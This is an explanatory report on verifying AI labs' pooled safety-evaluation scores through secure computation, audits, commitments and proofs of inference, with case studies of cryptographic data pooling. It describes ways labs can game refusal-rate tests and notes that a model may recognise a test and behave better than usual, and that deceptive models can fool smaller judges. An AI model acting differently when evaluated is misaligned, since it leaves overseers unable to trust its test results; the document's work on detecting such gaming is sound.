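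By the same logic, A would enter 100 and its rivals would enter 0 whatever they had measured, so readers would learn nothing. But the labs have one advantage over Ziv's firms. They all test the same model, so each lab's score is evidence about what the others should have found. Goltsman and Pavlov show that some honest communication may become possible when firms' costs are related.

They also show that a mediator who reveals less can make honesty more profitable than lying. In their example, the price is 3 minus total output, and each of two firms has a unit cost of either 0 or 2. Suppose each firm has a 70 per cent chance of low costs and can make at most 0.9 units. If the firms announce their costs openly, a high-cost firm earns 0.035 on average by telling the truth and 0.069 by pretending to have low costs. Now suppose they report privately to a mediator, who makes an announcement only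 when both report high costs. Lying then earns 0.032, less than telling the truth, because the liar no longer learns its rival's cost and has to guess how much to produce.

MPC could replace that mediator, which is an argument for releasing filtered results. Goltsman and Pavlov mention a possible historical example, the Sugar Institute, a cartel of American refiners from 1928 to 1936 that may have kept its members' data confidential partly to get honest reports. However, the method deters only participants who need the information. Lab A already knows its own model well, and it can't be denied a result that everyone can read.

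### Misleading with true numbers

A lab can also distort the result using only scores that it measured. The simplest way is to run the test many times and enter the best score. Suppose the true refusal rate of A's model is 92 per cent and A runs 20 tests of 100 prompts each. The best score will average about 97 per cent. With 1,000 prompts per test, it would average about 93.6 per cent, so a large minimum number of prompts removes most of the advantage. A's rivals can distort the result in the other direction by entering their worst score.

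There is good evidence that companies select results when the rules let them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. The data covered two million comparisons and 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. An unstated policy let some providers test many versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. Between January and March 2025, just before Meta released Llama 4, it had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard and Google had ten. The study found no private models from academic labs.

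To measure the advantage of choosing the best of several scores, researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked in between. The margins of error were about 20 points, so the gap is consistent with chance, but a provider that can choose the higher score gains 17 points without improving the model. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. In a simulation, the best of 20 versions scored about 50 points higher than a single submission, although the paper's summary reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions.

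Singh and colleagues did not have the scores of Meta's private versions, so their work can't show how much Meta gained. Many of them also worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. Still, the result of the experiment with identical models doesn't depend on anyone's motives. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites the 27 versions as a reason to treat benchmark hacking as urgent. Chatbot Arena measures which answers people like, but picking the best of several scores works the same way when the test measures refusals.

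A could also choose an easy test. A specification can fix the topics and the general difficulty but not every prompt, so A could pick blatant requests that its model always refuses, while its rivals pick borderline ones. A could even train its model on the prompts it picked, which could raise its score. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a similar test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks.

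Finally, a lab can change the industry average without lying by declining to join. If the labs are averaging their own models' refusal rates and the lab with 82 stays out, the average rises from 90 to 92.7.

Singh and colleagues recommend banning the withdrawal of scores and limiting private versions, perhaps to three at a time. Labs could adopt similar rules without revealing any scores. They could register each test before running it, enter the average of all registered runs, and publish the names of labs that declined an invitation.

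### Paying labs to agree with one another

Payments could also make honesty worthwhile. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that suitable payments can make truth-telling an equilibrium for any yes-or-no function if participants' inputs are correlated, as verdicts on the same model should be. No payment can do this for a reversible function if the inputs are independent.

Peer prediction, which can rank sources by how their answers match, is also the best-known way to set such payments. In the version that Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) use in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, a separate predictor, called the expert, estimates how likely another participant's answer is before and after seeing the first participant's answer. The reward is

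log Pr(other's answer | own answer) − log Pr(other's answer)

Suppose the expert gives a 50 per cent chance that C will report "below 95". The expert raises this to 80 per cent if B reports "below 95" and lowers it to 20 per cent if B reports the opposite. B measured 91, so it too thinks C has an 80 per cent chance of reporting "below 95". With natural logarithms, if B tells the truth, it gains 0.47 if C agrees and loses 0.92 if C doesn't, for an average gain of 0.19. If B lies, it loses 0.64 on average.

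Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction on language models. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to be less truthful, then retrained it with peer-prediction rewards. This recovered most of the lost truthfulness, even though the expert was a model about 60 times smaller. Using a small model to judge answers directly worked much worse. When deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge did worse than random guessing.

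The theory behind these results applies poorly to four labs. The main theorem assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs, and it protects only against a participant who lies alone. A second theorem allows different beliefs but requires many participants. If the two constants that limit how widely beliefs vary add up to 1, it requires about 626 participants and as many experts to guarantee with 95 per cent probability that nobody can gain more than 0.1 by lying about a yes-or-no answer.

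With so few participants, an honest lab may also have to pay for disagreeing with the others. Dorner and colleagues restore honesty in their model by charging each participant a constant times its squared distance from the average, then sharing each charge among the others. With four participants, the constant must be more than 1/8. At exactly 1/8, D would pay 5.9 units and A 3.4, while B would receive 4.6 and C 4.75. If all four scores are honest, D pays the most because it ran the strictest test. Anyone who knew D's payment and the published spread could also work out how far D's score was from the average.

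Collusion is the more serious problem, since participants can earn the reward by agreeing on an answer in advance. In the 2014 experiment *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues put more than 3,000 online workers into groups of three or four for 20 or 30 rounds. Each player secretly received one of two kinds of sweet and was paid according to how their claim about it compared with the others' claims. Under one payment rule, honest players would earn $0.91 on average, but a group that always claimed the same sweet would earn $1.20 or $1.50. Most players settled on such a pattern when it paid better, although they couldn't talk to each other. Other payment rules discouraged this but still didn't make players honest. When pay didn't depend on peer prediction, most players told the truth.

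Labs can talk to each other, and A has already announced an obvious answer for them to agree on. Waggoner and Chen (2014) prove in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* that rewarding participants for matching answers gets them to report what they all know, not what each has found out privately. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) similarly concludes that no scheme based only on participants' reports can guarantee that honesty earns the highest reward if they can coordinate on something irrelevant and easy to observe, such as the length of an essay they are supposed to grade. The four labs could coordinate on "95" in the same way and avoid the work of testing. Even without collusion, peer prediction would reward labs for the errors they share.

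### Random audits

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown found that a simpler scheme works better: compare a random sample of reports with trusted evaluations, pay for accuracy on the sampled reports, and pay a flat amount for the rest. Honesty is the best choice under this scheme whatever the others do, and it needs fewer trusted evaluations than the schemes they examined that combine checks with peer prediction. Peer prediction may still save money where trusted evaluations are very expensive, and *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) proposes measuring peer prediction by how much checking it can replace. But an outside assessor can test a released model's refusal rate fairly cheaply, so labs have little reason to rely on peer prediction.

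The penalty has to be large, because a liar will usually get away with it. If a lie is worth *G*, the chance of detection is *q* and the penalty is *F*, lying stops paying on average only when

*F* > *G* / *q*

If a lab can gain 10 million dollars by entering false results and has a 5 per cent chance of being caught, a penalty deters it only if it exceeds 200 million dollars. If a lab that is caught also loses the gain, the penalty need only exceed 190 million.

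Existing fines are far too small to deter a lab from entering false results. Under SB 53, California's Attorney General can seek up to 1 million dollars per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Lawmakers had reduced the maximum from 10 million. With a 5 per cent chance of detection, a fine of 1 million deters only gains below 50,000 dollars, and it would not deter a gain of 10 million even if detection were certain. The loss of trust after a proven lie could cost a lab much more than the fine, especially if it sells to governments, but nobody can reliably estimate that cost in advance.

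More frequent audits are more practical than huge penalties. If an assessor audits one of the four labs at random in each round and catches four out of five false scores there, the chance of detection is 20 per cent and the required penalty falls to 50 million. Auditing all four labs reduces the penalty to 12.5 million. The labs could pay that much in advance as a deposit, though they should ask the antitrust authorities first, given Ziv's warning about agreements to punish false reports.

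An assessor who reruns the test would miss small lies. If the true refusal rate is 90 per cent and both D and the assessor use 1,000 prompts, their honest results will differ by chance with a standard error of 1.3 points. To avoid false accusations, the assessor would have to ignore differences of up to about four points, and a lie of that size would move the mean by one point. If three rivals each understated their scores by four points, the mean would fall by three. The assessor could catch smaller lies by comparing each entered score with the lab's own transcripts, if the lab can prove that the transcripts come from a test it actually ran.

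## Tying the entered scores to tests that were run

The least the servers can demand is that an entered score be possible. If nobody checks, lab A can enter 117 instead of 97, which raises the total to 380 and the mean to exactly 95. Everyone would see a plausible result, and nobody would see the impossible number behind it. (A score of 4,000 would do less harm, because everyone would notice a mean of 1,066.)

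### Range checks

*Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) describes a system that collects statistics from millions of phones or cars and rejects impossible values without seeing them. Each participant sends the servers shares of its number and of a proof that the number is valid.

For a refusal rate of 97%, A could share the seven binary digits of 97 and the seven binary digits of 100 − 97 = 3. The servers must check that the two numbers add up to 100, which takes only addition, and that each digit *b* is 0 or 1, which is true exactly when *b* × *b* = *b*. A score of 117 fails because 100 − 117 is negative and can't be written in seven binary digits.

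In Prio, A does the 14 multiplications itself. It draws one polynomial *f* through all the left-hand factors and another, *g*, through all the right-hand factors, adding a random point to each polynomial to hide the factors. It then shares the coefficients of their product *h*. The servers check on shares that *f* × *g* = *h* at one random point, which takes one secret multiplication instead of 14. If A cheated, *f* × *g* and *h* are different polynomials of degree 28 or less, so they agree on at most 28 of the points the modulus allows. In a test with five servers around the world, Prio was 5.7 times slower than collecting the data with no privacy, while conventional zero-knowledge proofs made the servers 267 times slower.

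Prio catches bad inputs only if all its servers are honest, so it suits outside operators better than labs that run their own servers. Those labs could instead use SPDZ and check each score's range with two secure comparisons. With either method, a false value within the allowed range still passes, as Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh acknowledge.

### Commitments and random checks

To do better, the labs have to tie each score to records of a test. Each lab can first commit to 1,000 records, each containing the prompt, transcript, grade and model version. Instead of one score, it then enters the 1,000 grades as shares, with 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else, and the servers add them up.

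The commitment can be very short. The lab attaches a random number to each record and hashes the two together, which gives a fingerprint that in practice no other data will match. It then builds a Merkle tree by hashing the fingerprints in pairs, hashing the results in pairs, and so on until one is left. The lab publishes only that last fingerprint. To open a record later, the lab reveals the record, its random number and ten fingerprints from the tree, from which anyone can recompute the published one.

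After the labs have entered their grades, an assessor picks 30 of each lab's records at random. The lab opens them, the servers open the 30 matching grades, and the assessor checks that each grade fits its transcript. Suppose D has falsified 100 of its 1,000 records to lower its score by ten points. The chance that the assessor misses all of them is

(900/1,000) × (899/999) × … × (871/971) ≈ 0.04

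so the assessor finds at least one with a probability of 96 per cent. Smaller lies are much safer. If D falsifies only ten records, the probability falls to 26 per cent, and the assessor would have to open about 260 records to raise it to 95. But those ten records move the mean of the four labs by only a quarter of a point.

The lab must not be able to influence which records the assessor picks. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, measured how quickly a lab could cheat if the sample is derived from the commitment, a common shortcut. The lab can commit, see which items the sample would contain, change something trivial and try again. In a test with the small language model GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. At that speed, D would need about 25 attempts, or a third of a second, to find a commitment whose sample avoids all 100 false records. Lim and Yong therefore want an independent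 service to record exactly one commitment per test before anyone knows the random number that determines the sample. A lab that refuses to open its records after seeing the sample should fail the test.

Each check discloses 30 prompts and transcripts per lab. If only the assessor sees them, the lab can use the prompts again.

Cankaya's Machine Intelligence Research Institute working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a similar scheme for arms-control agreements on AI. A country would hand over only hashes of what its data centres computed, and inspectors could later demand random samples to examine inside the monitored site. Cankaya warns that inspectors couldn't tell from a mismatch alone whether it came from cheating, a software bug or a flipped bit. If cheats can always blame a malfunction, the checks deter less, so both sides need to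 agree beforehand on how they will investigate mismatches.

The main weakness for the labs is that a commitment proves only that a record existed at a certain time. D could write 100 harmful answers, attribute them to A's model, grade them correctly and commit to them. The assessor can rerun the 30 opened prompts, but a model's answers vary between runs. If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt one time in 20, 20 reruns will all come out safe 36 per cent of the time, and an honest lab would appear to have forged its record.

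### Signed inputs

Scores are harder to forge if someone outside the lab signs them. Dutta, Ganesh and colleagues (2022) propose a general way to add signed inputs to MPC protocols based on linear secret sharing, which includes additive sharing and Shamir's scheme. An outside evaluator would run or supervise the lab's test and sign the score. The lab would still enter the score as shares, and the servers would confirm that it matches the signature without seeing the score.

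A lab can then no longer change its score, but it could still hire several evaluators and enter the result it likes best, unless the labs agree on one evaluator for each lab and one signature per round. If the same evaluator worked for all four labs, it would know all four scores and could announce the mean itself, which would make the MPC pointless.

Lab A could also sign every answer its model sends to B, C and D through the API, together with the prompt and the model version. Those three labs have a motive to lower A's score, and their easiest lie would be to invent answers. Signing would prevent this because they can't forge A's signature, and it would add almost no overhead. They could still grade harshly or pick unusually hard prompts.

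But A's signature proves only that the answer came from A's server. A knows which accounts belong to its rivals and could give them a more cautious model than its customers get.

### Proving which model answered

A zero-knowledge proof can rule out that substitution. It shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. A would first publish a commitment to its model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. It would then prove, for each prompt, that the committed weights produce the given answer. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) used such proofs to show that models with private weights had achieved stated scores on public test data.

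Most of a language model's running time goes into multiplying matrices, and every entry of a matrix product is a long sum. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that many systems therefore rely on the sumcheck protocol, which checks a sum without adding up its terms. Suppose A claims that four committed numbers, arranged in the rows (3, 5) and (2, 7), add up to 17.

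1. A sends the two row totals, 8 and 9. The checker confirms that they add up to 17.
2. The checker picks a random number, say 10, and asks about an imaginary row 10, which continues the pattern from row 0 to row 1. Its total has to be 8 + 10 × (9 − 8) = 18.
3. A sends that row's two entries, −7 and 25. The checker confirms that they add up to 18.
4. The checker picks a random column, say 4, where the entry has to be −7 + 4 × 32 = 121, and checks this one number against the commitment.

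If the sum were wrong, A would have to send at least one false total, and the error would almost certainly carry through every later step to the last number, where the check against the commitment would expose it. Each round halves the problem, so a sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds. Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a prime. For operations that aren't sums, such as exponentials, A uses a table of all valid input-output pairs and proves that each pair it used is in the table.

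Until recently this was far too slow. In November 2025, *DiFR* (2025) called such proofs impractical for language models, citing a system that needed 2,646 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) for a model with 7 billion parameters. That system was *ZKTorch* (2025), which ran on ordinary processors. Three systems from autumn 2026 are much faster:

- *zkLLMPoT* (2026) is a system for proving claims about training. It does so by proving how well the finished model performs on inputs that an auditor chose, which is close to what the labs need.
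- Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proves whole replies from models whose weights are public.
- Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which also hides the weights.

| System | Model | Proving time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKTorch | GPT-2, 0.1 billion parameters | 599 seconds | CPUs |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for 512 tokens | One GPU |
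| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | One GPU |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens | One GPU |

The trend is clear even though the systems don't all prove the same thing and Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for any one token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that FlashProve takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as serving the model normally, and that each proof takes about 17 seconds to check. At those rates, a test of 1,000 prompts with 1,024 tokens each would take less than three hours to prove on one GPU and about five hours to check. With Sable, 1,000 requests of 4,096 tokens would take 26 hours and cost about 64 dollars, which is negligible for an AI lab.

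Labs could avoid most of that work by combining proofs with random checks. B commits to its transcripts as before, the assessor opens 30 of them at random, and A proves only those 30 answers, which FlashProve could do in about five minutes. Proving only 30 answers would also keep B's other 970 prompts from the assessor, who has to see a prompt to check its proof.

Another way to reduce proving time is to prove only parts of each computation. Lim and Yong divided a 70-billion-parameter model into 163 chunks and proved the first, the last and three random ones, which took 21 minutes on a CPU server. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to all the intermediate values of a 7-billion-parameter model in 5.8 milliseconds and then opens selected ones, whereas a full proof with an older system took 388 seconds. A lab that used entirely different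 weights would falsify nearly every chunk and get caught. But a lab might be able to cheat by pushing the intermediate values towards a refusal at a single layer, and Lim and Yong's sample would find one false chunk only 1.9 per cent of the time.

### Loopholes in the proofs

The fast systems prove the computations of a simplified model that uses whole numbers. Ordinary models use floating-point arithmetic, and their results can change with the order in which the hardware adds numbers, so there is no single correct answer to prove. Solberg found that the whole-number version of Qwen2.5 picked the same next token as the original at 86 per cent of positions. Two newer models lost less than two percentage points on standard knowledge and maths tests. Nobody seems to have measured whether refusal rates change. If A's customers get the ordinary version, A has proved something about a similar model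 rather than the product itself.

A could also exploit randomness by generating 20 answers to a dangerous request and sending the safest. Sable prevents this by making the random choices depend on a number that the client supplies. FlashProve doesn't check these choices, according to Solberg, and its default setting proves only one token per request. It also accepts a reply that A has cut short. Some models apologise and then help anyway, so A could stop the answer after the apology to make it look like a refusal.

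Sable checks the choices and the ending but is not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs reveal enough to reconstruct all the weights, so a lab with a secret model would have revealed it after about 19 tests of 1,000 prompts each. Lab A would want both FlashProve's secrecy and Sable's stricter checks, but neither system offers both yet.

Even then, the proof covers A's answers but not B's grades. If B grades with an AI model, B could commit to that model and prove its outputs in the same way. If people grade the answers, the assessor has to read the transcripts.

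### Running the same prompts twice

In duplicate testing, two labs run some of the same prompts on A's model, and the servers compare their results. This needs no proofs about the model and also checks the grading. Suppose an outside body writes the prompts for labs C and D, gives each lab 1,000, and puts the same 200 in both sets without saying which. The servers add up the refusals each lab recorded on the 200 duplicates, subtract one total from the other, and use a secure comparison to check whether the difference exceeds a tolerance. They publish only "match" or "mismatch".

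The tolerance has to allow for the randomness in A's answers. If the model refuses each prompt 90 per cent of the time, the difference between two honest labs has a standard error of

√(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 200) = 0.03

or 3 percentage points. To avoid false alarms, the labs might ignore differences of up to three standard errors, or 9 points. D's ten-point lie would then often escape.

That is the worst case, because models tend to be consistent on most prompts. Suppose A's model always refuses 170 of the 200, always answers ten, and refuses the other 20 half the time. The overall rate is still 90 per cent, but only those 20 prompts vary, so the standard error falls to 1.6 points and the tolerance to about 5. The servers would then detect a score misreported by ten points nearly every time. Somebody has to run the duplicates many times beforehand to set the tolerance. If A's system fixed its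 random choices as Sable does, honest labs would get identical answers and any remaining difference would come from the grading.

The method also helps explain honest disagreement. C measured 90 and D measured 82. If they agree on the duplicates, D's own prompts were probably harder. If they still differ by 8 points on the duplicates, the cause is D's grading, different test conditions or a lie. A mismatch doesn't show which lab is at fault, so a third lab or the assessor would have to run the same prompts.

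Duplicates also show one lab's prompts to another, so if C had written them, D could train its own model on them. An outside author would avoid this, but the labs would no longer contribute their own ideas about what to test, which was a large part of the reason for having four of them. Duplicates also don't protect against two labs that coordinate their lies. Choosing the pairs at random after the labs have committed to their records makes coordination harder, unless all three of A's rivals take part. A sees both labs' requests arrive, so it could tell an ally which prompts are the duplicates.

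### A genuine test and a true claim

A's claim could still be false even if all these checks work and the labs have shown that the committed model refused 970 of 1,000 committed prompts.

Customers may be using a different model from the one tested, and Pogorelec notes that an outside evaluator has no way to check. A could close part of this gap by using the same public commitment for the model it serves to customers and also proving that a random sample of their answers came from that model. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes proving which version of a model is running as feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Secure enclaves can provide similar evidence. But a commitment to the weights doesn't cover the filters and hidden instructions that are also part of the product.

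The proofs also don't show whether A ran other tests and left them out. Cankaya's design would record everything, using devices that copy all the network traffic in a data centre and guards who watch the building, but this is far more than checking a refusal rate requires. A simpler option is for A to commit to its weights before a public random number selects the prompts from a fixed pool and sets the model's random choices. Only one set of answers is then possible, so rerunning the test would give the same score.

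No cryptographic check can determine whether the prompts were blatant or subtle, or whether they resemble what an attacker would try. The labs have to settle those questions when they write the specification.

The hardest gap to close is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. All the proofs would still be valid, since the committed model did give those answers, and duplicate tests would match because both labs would see the same good behaviour. One remedy is to grade real conversations, with A committing to its customer logs the way the labs commit to their test records. But this raises privacy problems for customers, and dangerous requests are rare in ordinary use. If they make up one conversation in 10,000, finding 1,000 of them would mean searching ten million conversations.

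## What happened when other organisations pooled secrets this way

Danish farmers, Boston employers and a group of large companies have all used MPC to pool figures they wanted to keep secret from competitors, the public or a powerful customer. Their experience is the best available evidence on whether labs would take part and how organisers deal with false inputs.

### A sugar beet auction in Denmark

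Danisco was the only company in Denmark that processed sugar beets, and several thousand farmers held contracts to supply it. When the EU cut its support for beet production, the contracts needed to move to the farms that could use them most profitably. Farmers traded them through a nationwide double auction, in which each farmer states how much they would buy or sell at every possible price, and the auctioneer finds the price at which supply meets demand.

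It was hard to find an acceptable auctioneer. *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live* (Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, 2009) explains that bids reveal a farmer's finances and productivity, which Danisco could exploit when it renegotiated the contracts. But Danisco administered the contracts and held some of them as security for farmers' debts, so it insisted on a role in running the auction. Hiring a consulting firm would have been very expensive. Instead, three servers acted as the auctioneer: one for Danisco, one for the growers' association DKS, and one for the research project that built the system.

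The servers used Shamir's scheme, not additive sharing, and any two of them could have reconstructed every bid. To see the farmers' bids, Danisco would have needed help from the farmers' own association or from the researchers. That is a better safeguard than hiring two cloud companies and trusting them not to collude.

The protocol was secure only against passive adversaries. The three operators did not expect one another to tamper with the computation, but none wanted to be responsible for storing the bids. As Bogetoft and colleagues put it, they could "choose not to know" the data. They also avoided a long negotiation over who could see the bids and who would be liable for a leak.

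A program on each farmer's computer encrypted the bid and sent it to a database, so farmers did not have to be online for the computation. On 14 January 2008, a representative of each operator plugged in a USB stick holding a key and typed a password, and the servers started. There were 1,229 bidders and some 2,400 bids, according to Copenhagen Business School's *First-ever large-scale economic application of multi-party computation* (2008). Each bid listed a quantity for each of 4,000 prices, or about nine million numbers across all bids.

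The servers compared total supply with total demand at the middle price, then at the middle of the remaining half, and so on, which took about 12 comparisons. They could safely publish each result because anyone could work it out from the final price, as in the median search described earlier. They then revealed the amount that each farmer would buy or sell at that price. About 25,000 tons of production rights changed hands.

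Bogetoft and colleagues did not time the real auction, because they thought it wrong to compute anything they had not told the farmers about. Instead, they ran timing tests with random bids on the same equipment. With about 500 or more bidders, decrypting the bids into shares took longer than searching for the price.

They had also considered a less demanding method, in which one party removes the names and shuffles the encrypted bids, and another decrypts them. They rejected it because even anonymous bids would show how much farmers would trade at other prices, information valuable to a monopolist. An anonymous list of the four labs' scores would also reveal more than the result the labs need.

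The system did not check the bids for cheating. Bogetoft and colleagues describe a way to reject bids with numbers that are too large or in the wrong order, but they left it out because it would have slowed the computation. A farmer would have had to write their own software to submit such a bid, and putting the numbers in the wrong order could not have helped them.

Unlike a test score, a bid also commits the bidder to something. A farmer who offers to buy 100 tons at a certain price has to buy them if the auction settles at that price, so exaggerating can be expensive. Lab D, by contrast, takes on no obligation by entering 0.

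In a survey taken after the bidding, 78 per cent of the responding farmers agreed that keeping their bids confidential was important, and only 3 per cent disagreed. But the survey covered only farmers who had decided to take part, so it can't show how many stayed away or would have joined an ordinary auction. Bogetoft and colleagues acknowledge that a major attraction was the cheap nationwide exchange, which had not existed before. Danisco and DKS were satisfied enough to run the auction again.

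### Wage gaps in Boston

The Boston Women's Workforce Council measures the area's gender and racial wage gaps every two years, according to its page *Ensuring Secure and Private Data Analysis*. Employers that sign its compact promise to examine their own pay data and contribute to the measurement. Lapets (2018), who helped develop the system, points out three drawbacks of having a trusted third party collect the data: every employer would have to trust it, attackers would have another target, and it might charge for taking on the liability.

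Boston University therefore built a web application for employers with "minimal expertise and no specialized resources" (Lapets, Volgushev and colleagues, *Secure Multi-Party Computation for Analytics Deployed as a Lightweight Web Application*). Employers enter their payroll data, which the software splits into pieces and masks with random numbers, according to Boston University's *The Boston Women’s Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline* (2023). By that description, the method is additive secret sharing or something close to it. A university server then computes the overall difference between men's and women's pay without learning any company's totals.

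Boston University's *Calculating Gender Pay Equity* says that a pilot in June 2015 gave the compact "renewed life". The council began actively recruiting employers and had 110 by March 2016. Boston University's *Addressing the Gender & Racial Wage Gaps with Data Science* reports that a later round covered 156,000 employees, 14 per cent of the area's workforce.

The council, as organiser, says employers contribute because the platform keeps their information secure, but employers may have had other motives. They make their pledge to the mayor's office as well as the council, so signing is good publicity, and the published result does not identify individual employers.

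An employer with a wide wage gap has little reason to falsify its figures, because its data barely affects an average over 100 or more employers. It can more easily refuse to sign. The result therefore covers only employers that volunteered, and the 30 per cent decline reported in 2023 could partly reflect changes in which employers took part. MPC does not prevent this, just as it could not stop D from raising the labs' industry average by staying out.

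Participation no longer depends only on goodwill. Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts* reports that the same technology now helps companies comply with a Massachusetts reporting law, and that most of them are reluctant to release such information publicly. A legislature could similarly require labs to submit test results while letting them keep individual scores secret. This would prevent labs from opting out, but it would not ensure that their scores were accurate.

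### SCRAM and the cost of cyberattacks

Of the three cases, MIT's SCRAM is the closest to the four labs' situation, because a few large companies used it to pool evidence of their own failures. Companies often say little about cyberattacks they suffer, for fear of harming their reputation or showing competitors how their security works. *Practical Homomorphic Encryption Implementations & Applications* (De Castro, 2020), a thesis by one of SCRAM's developers, reports that the team recruited seven firms from finance, health care, communications and retail services, with an average annual revenue of $24 billion. A later paper by the SCRAM team reports that six firms took part in the computation itself.

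The firms ran two computations on real data in April 2019:

- Each firm answered yes or no to whether it had adopted each of 171 security measures on a standard list. The result was the adoption rate for each measure.
- For each incident that cost at least 5,000 dollars, a firm entered the loss and named up to five measures that had failed or been missing. The program divided the loss equally among them and published the total for each measure.

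Vumetric's *MIT scientists unveil cybersecurity aggregation platform to gauge effective measures* (2020) reports 49 incidents, while MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments* reports 50.

SCRAM does not split the data into shares. It uses homomorphic encryption, and the firms share only the key:

1. All the firms start from the same public random value *a*. Firm *i* picks a secret key *s*<sub>i</sub> and publishes *as*<sub>i</sub> + *e*<sub>i</sub>, where *e*<sub>i</sub> is a small random error that hides the key.
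2. The published values add up to *as* + *e*, where *s* is the sum of all the secret keys. Anyone can encrypt data with this joint public key, but nobody knows *s*.
3. Each firm encrypts its table of answers. A central server adds up the encrypted tables, which it cannot read.
4. Each firm uses its own *s*<sub>i</sub> to compute part of the decryption, adds noise to protect its key, and publishes the result. Together, these parts reveal the totals.

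With this method, the firms don't have to run computing servers. As with additive sharing, any one firm can block the result by refusing to help at the end. The protocol is secure only against passive adversaries, but adding the same encrypted tables always gives the same answer, so each firm can check the server's work by repeating it.

However, the secrecy of the inputs depends on a lattice problem, unlike with additive shares. That problem belongs to the family that Anthropic's quantum attack of November 2026 concerns.

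De Castro gives no running time for the computations, but says the team spent four months working out the questions and input formats with the firms. Labs would probably need about as long to work out theirs.

SCRAM came close to testing a claim when it asked about unauthorised ports, which are network connections that a company should keep closed. Every firm said it blocked them, yet attacks through such ports accounted for some of the largest losses. The researchers concluded that even well-understood defences can fail. It is also possible that some firms had overstated their defences. The results can't settle this, because the totals combine measures that failed with measures that were missing. (An adoption rate of 100 per cent also reveals every firm's answer to that question, however good the encryption is.)

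Strong encryption did not persuade everyone to join. Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* quotes the researchers as saying that many of the firms they approached were interested but wanted to see the first results before contributing data. At a later conference with the Federal Reserve, some companies still hesitated, for competitive reasons, to share measures of their cyber risk, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT and Federal Reserve host cyber risk conference*. SCRAM did find more users, including 84 contributors to a study of municipalities, which have less to fear from one another than companies do. Weitzner (2024) presents the study in *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters*.

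### Twenty-five firms and four incidents

Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, used SCRAM to collect data from 25 large firms in one sector, with combined annual revenues of over $23 billion. The firms rated how fully they had implemented 22 security measures and reported their losses from January 2021 to June 2023. Only three firms reported any losses, which came from four incidents and totalled $580,000.

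That is 0.064 incidents per firm per year at an average of 145,000 dollars, so the average firm could expect to lose 9,280 dollars a year. To let each firm estimate its own risk privately, Reynolds and colleagues multiply this figure by

*G* = *e*<sup>−4.796*x*</sup>

where *x* is how far the firm's security is above or below the group's average, with more weight on the measures that firms blamed for losses. A firm 30 per cent below average has an *x* of −0.3 and a *G* of about 4.2, which gives an expected loss of about 39,000 dollars a year.

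This formula is much less reliable than it looks, because the curve is based on three points and only the average comes directly from the data. The researchers couldn't see which firms had suffered the losses, so they assumed a loss of 450,000 dollars for a firm 30 per cent below average and 50,000 dollars for a firm 15 per cent above. They conclude that the weakest firms gain the most from improving their security, but their assumptions had already built that pattern into the curve. The servers could have measured the relationship between security and losses on the hidden data, but the tools for that were still in development. Labs that want to know why their scores differ would also have to plan the calculation before they hide the data.

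With so few incidents, the published totals also reveal a lot about individual losses. The paper lists the losses blamed on each measure:

| Security measure | Losses blamed on it |
|---|---|
| Evaluating employees' skills | $325,000 |
| Regular training | $90,000 |
| Testing backups | $75,000 |
| Storing backups offline | $75,000 |
| Multi-factor authentication | $15,000 |

Each loss was divided equally among the measures blamed for it, so anyone can look for combinations of incidents that fit the results. One possibility is a loss of 300,000 dollars blamed on the first four measures, one of 30,000 blamed on training and authentication, and two totalling 250,000 blamed on employees' skills alone. Other combinations fit too, but a company that knew about one of the incidents could rule out many of them. The theses by Pence and Magrefty address this weakness of small groups.

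The firms reported their own figures, and nobody could inspect individual records. A checksum, a short code computed from the data, protected the upload but couldn't show whether the figures were true. The participants were surprised that the losses were so low, and several suggested that firms with good security had been more likely to join. Leaving out incidents would also have made the losses look low, and the researchers couldn't tell whether any firms had done so.

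### The record among AI labs

Reynolds and colleagues list other applications of cryptographic computing, including linking private data sets in Estonia, studying genomes, simulating electricity markets, matching banks' inventories and measuring the effect of advertising. Their list, which dates from early 2024, does not include pooling AI labs' safety evaluations. OpenAI and Anthropic did not use MPC when they tested each other's models in 2025, and it does not appear in the reported terms of the deal they nearly made in 2026.

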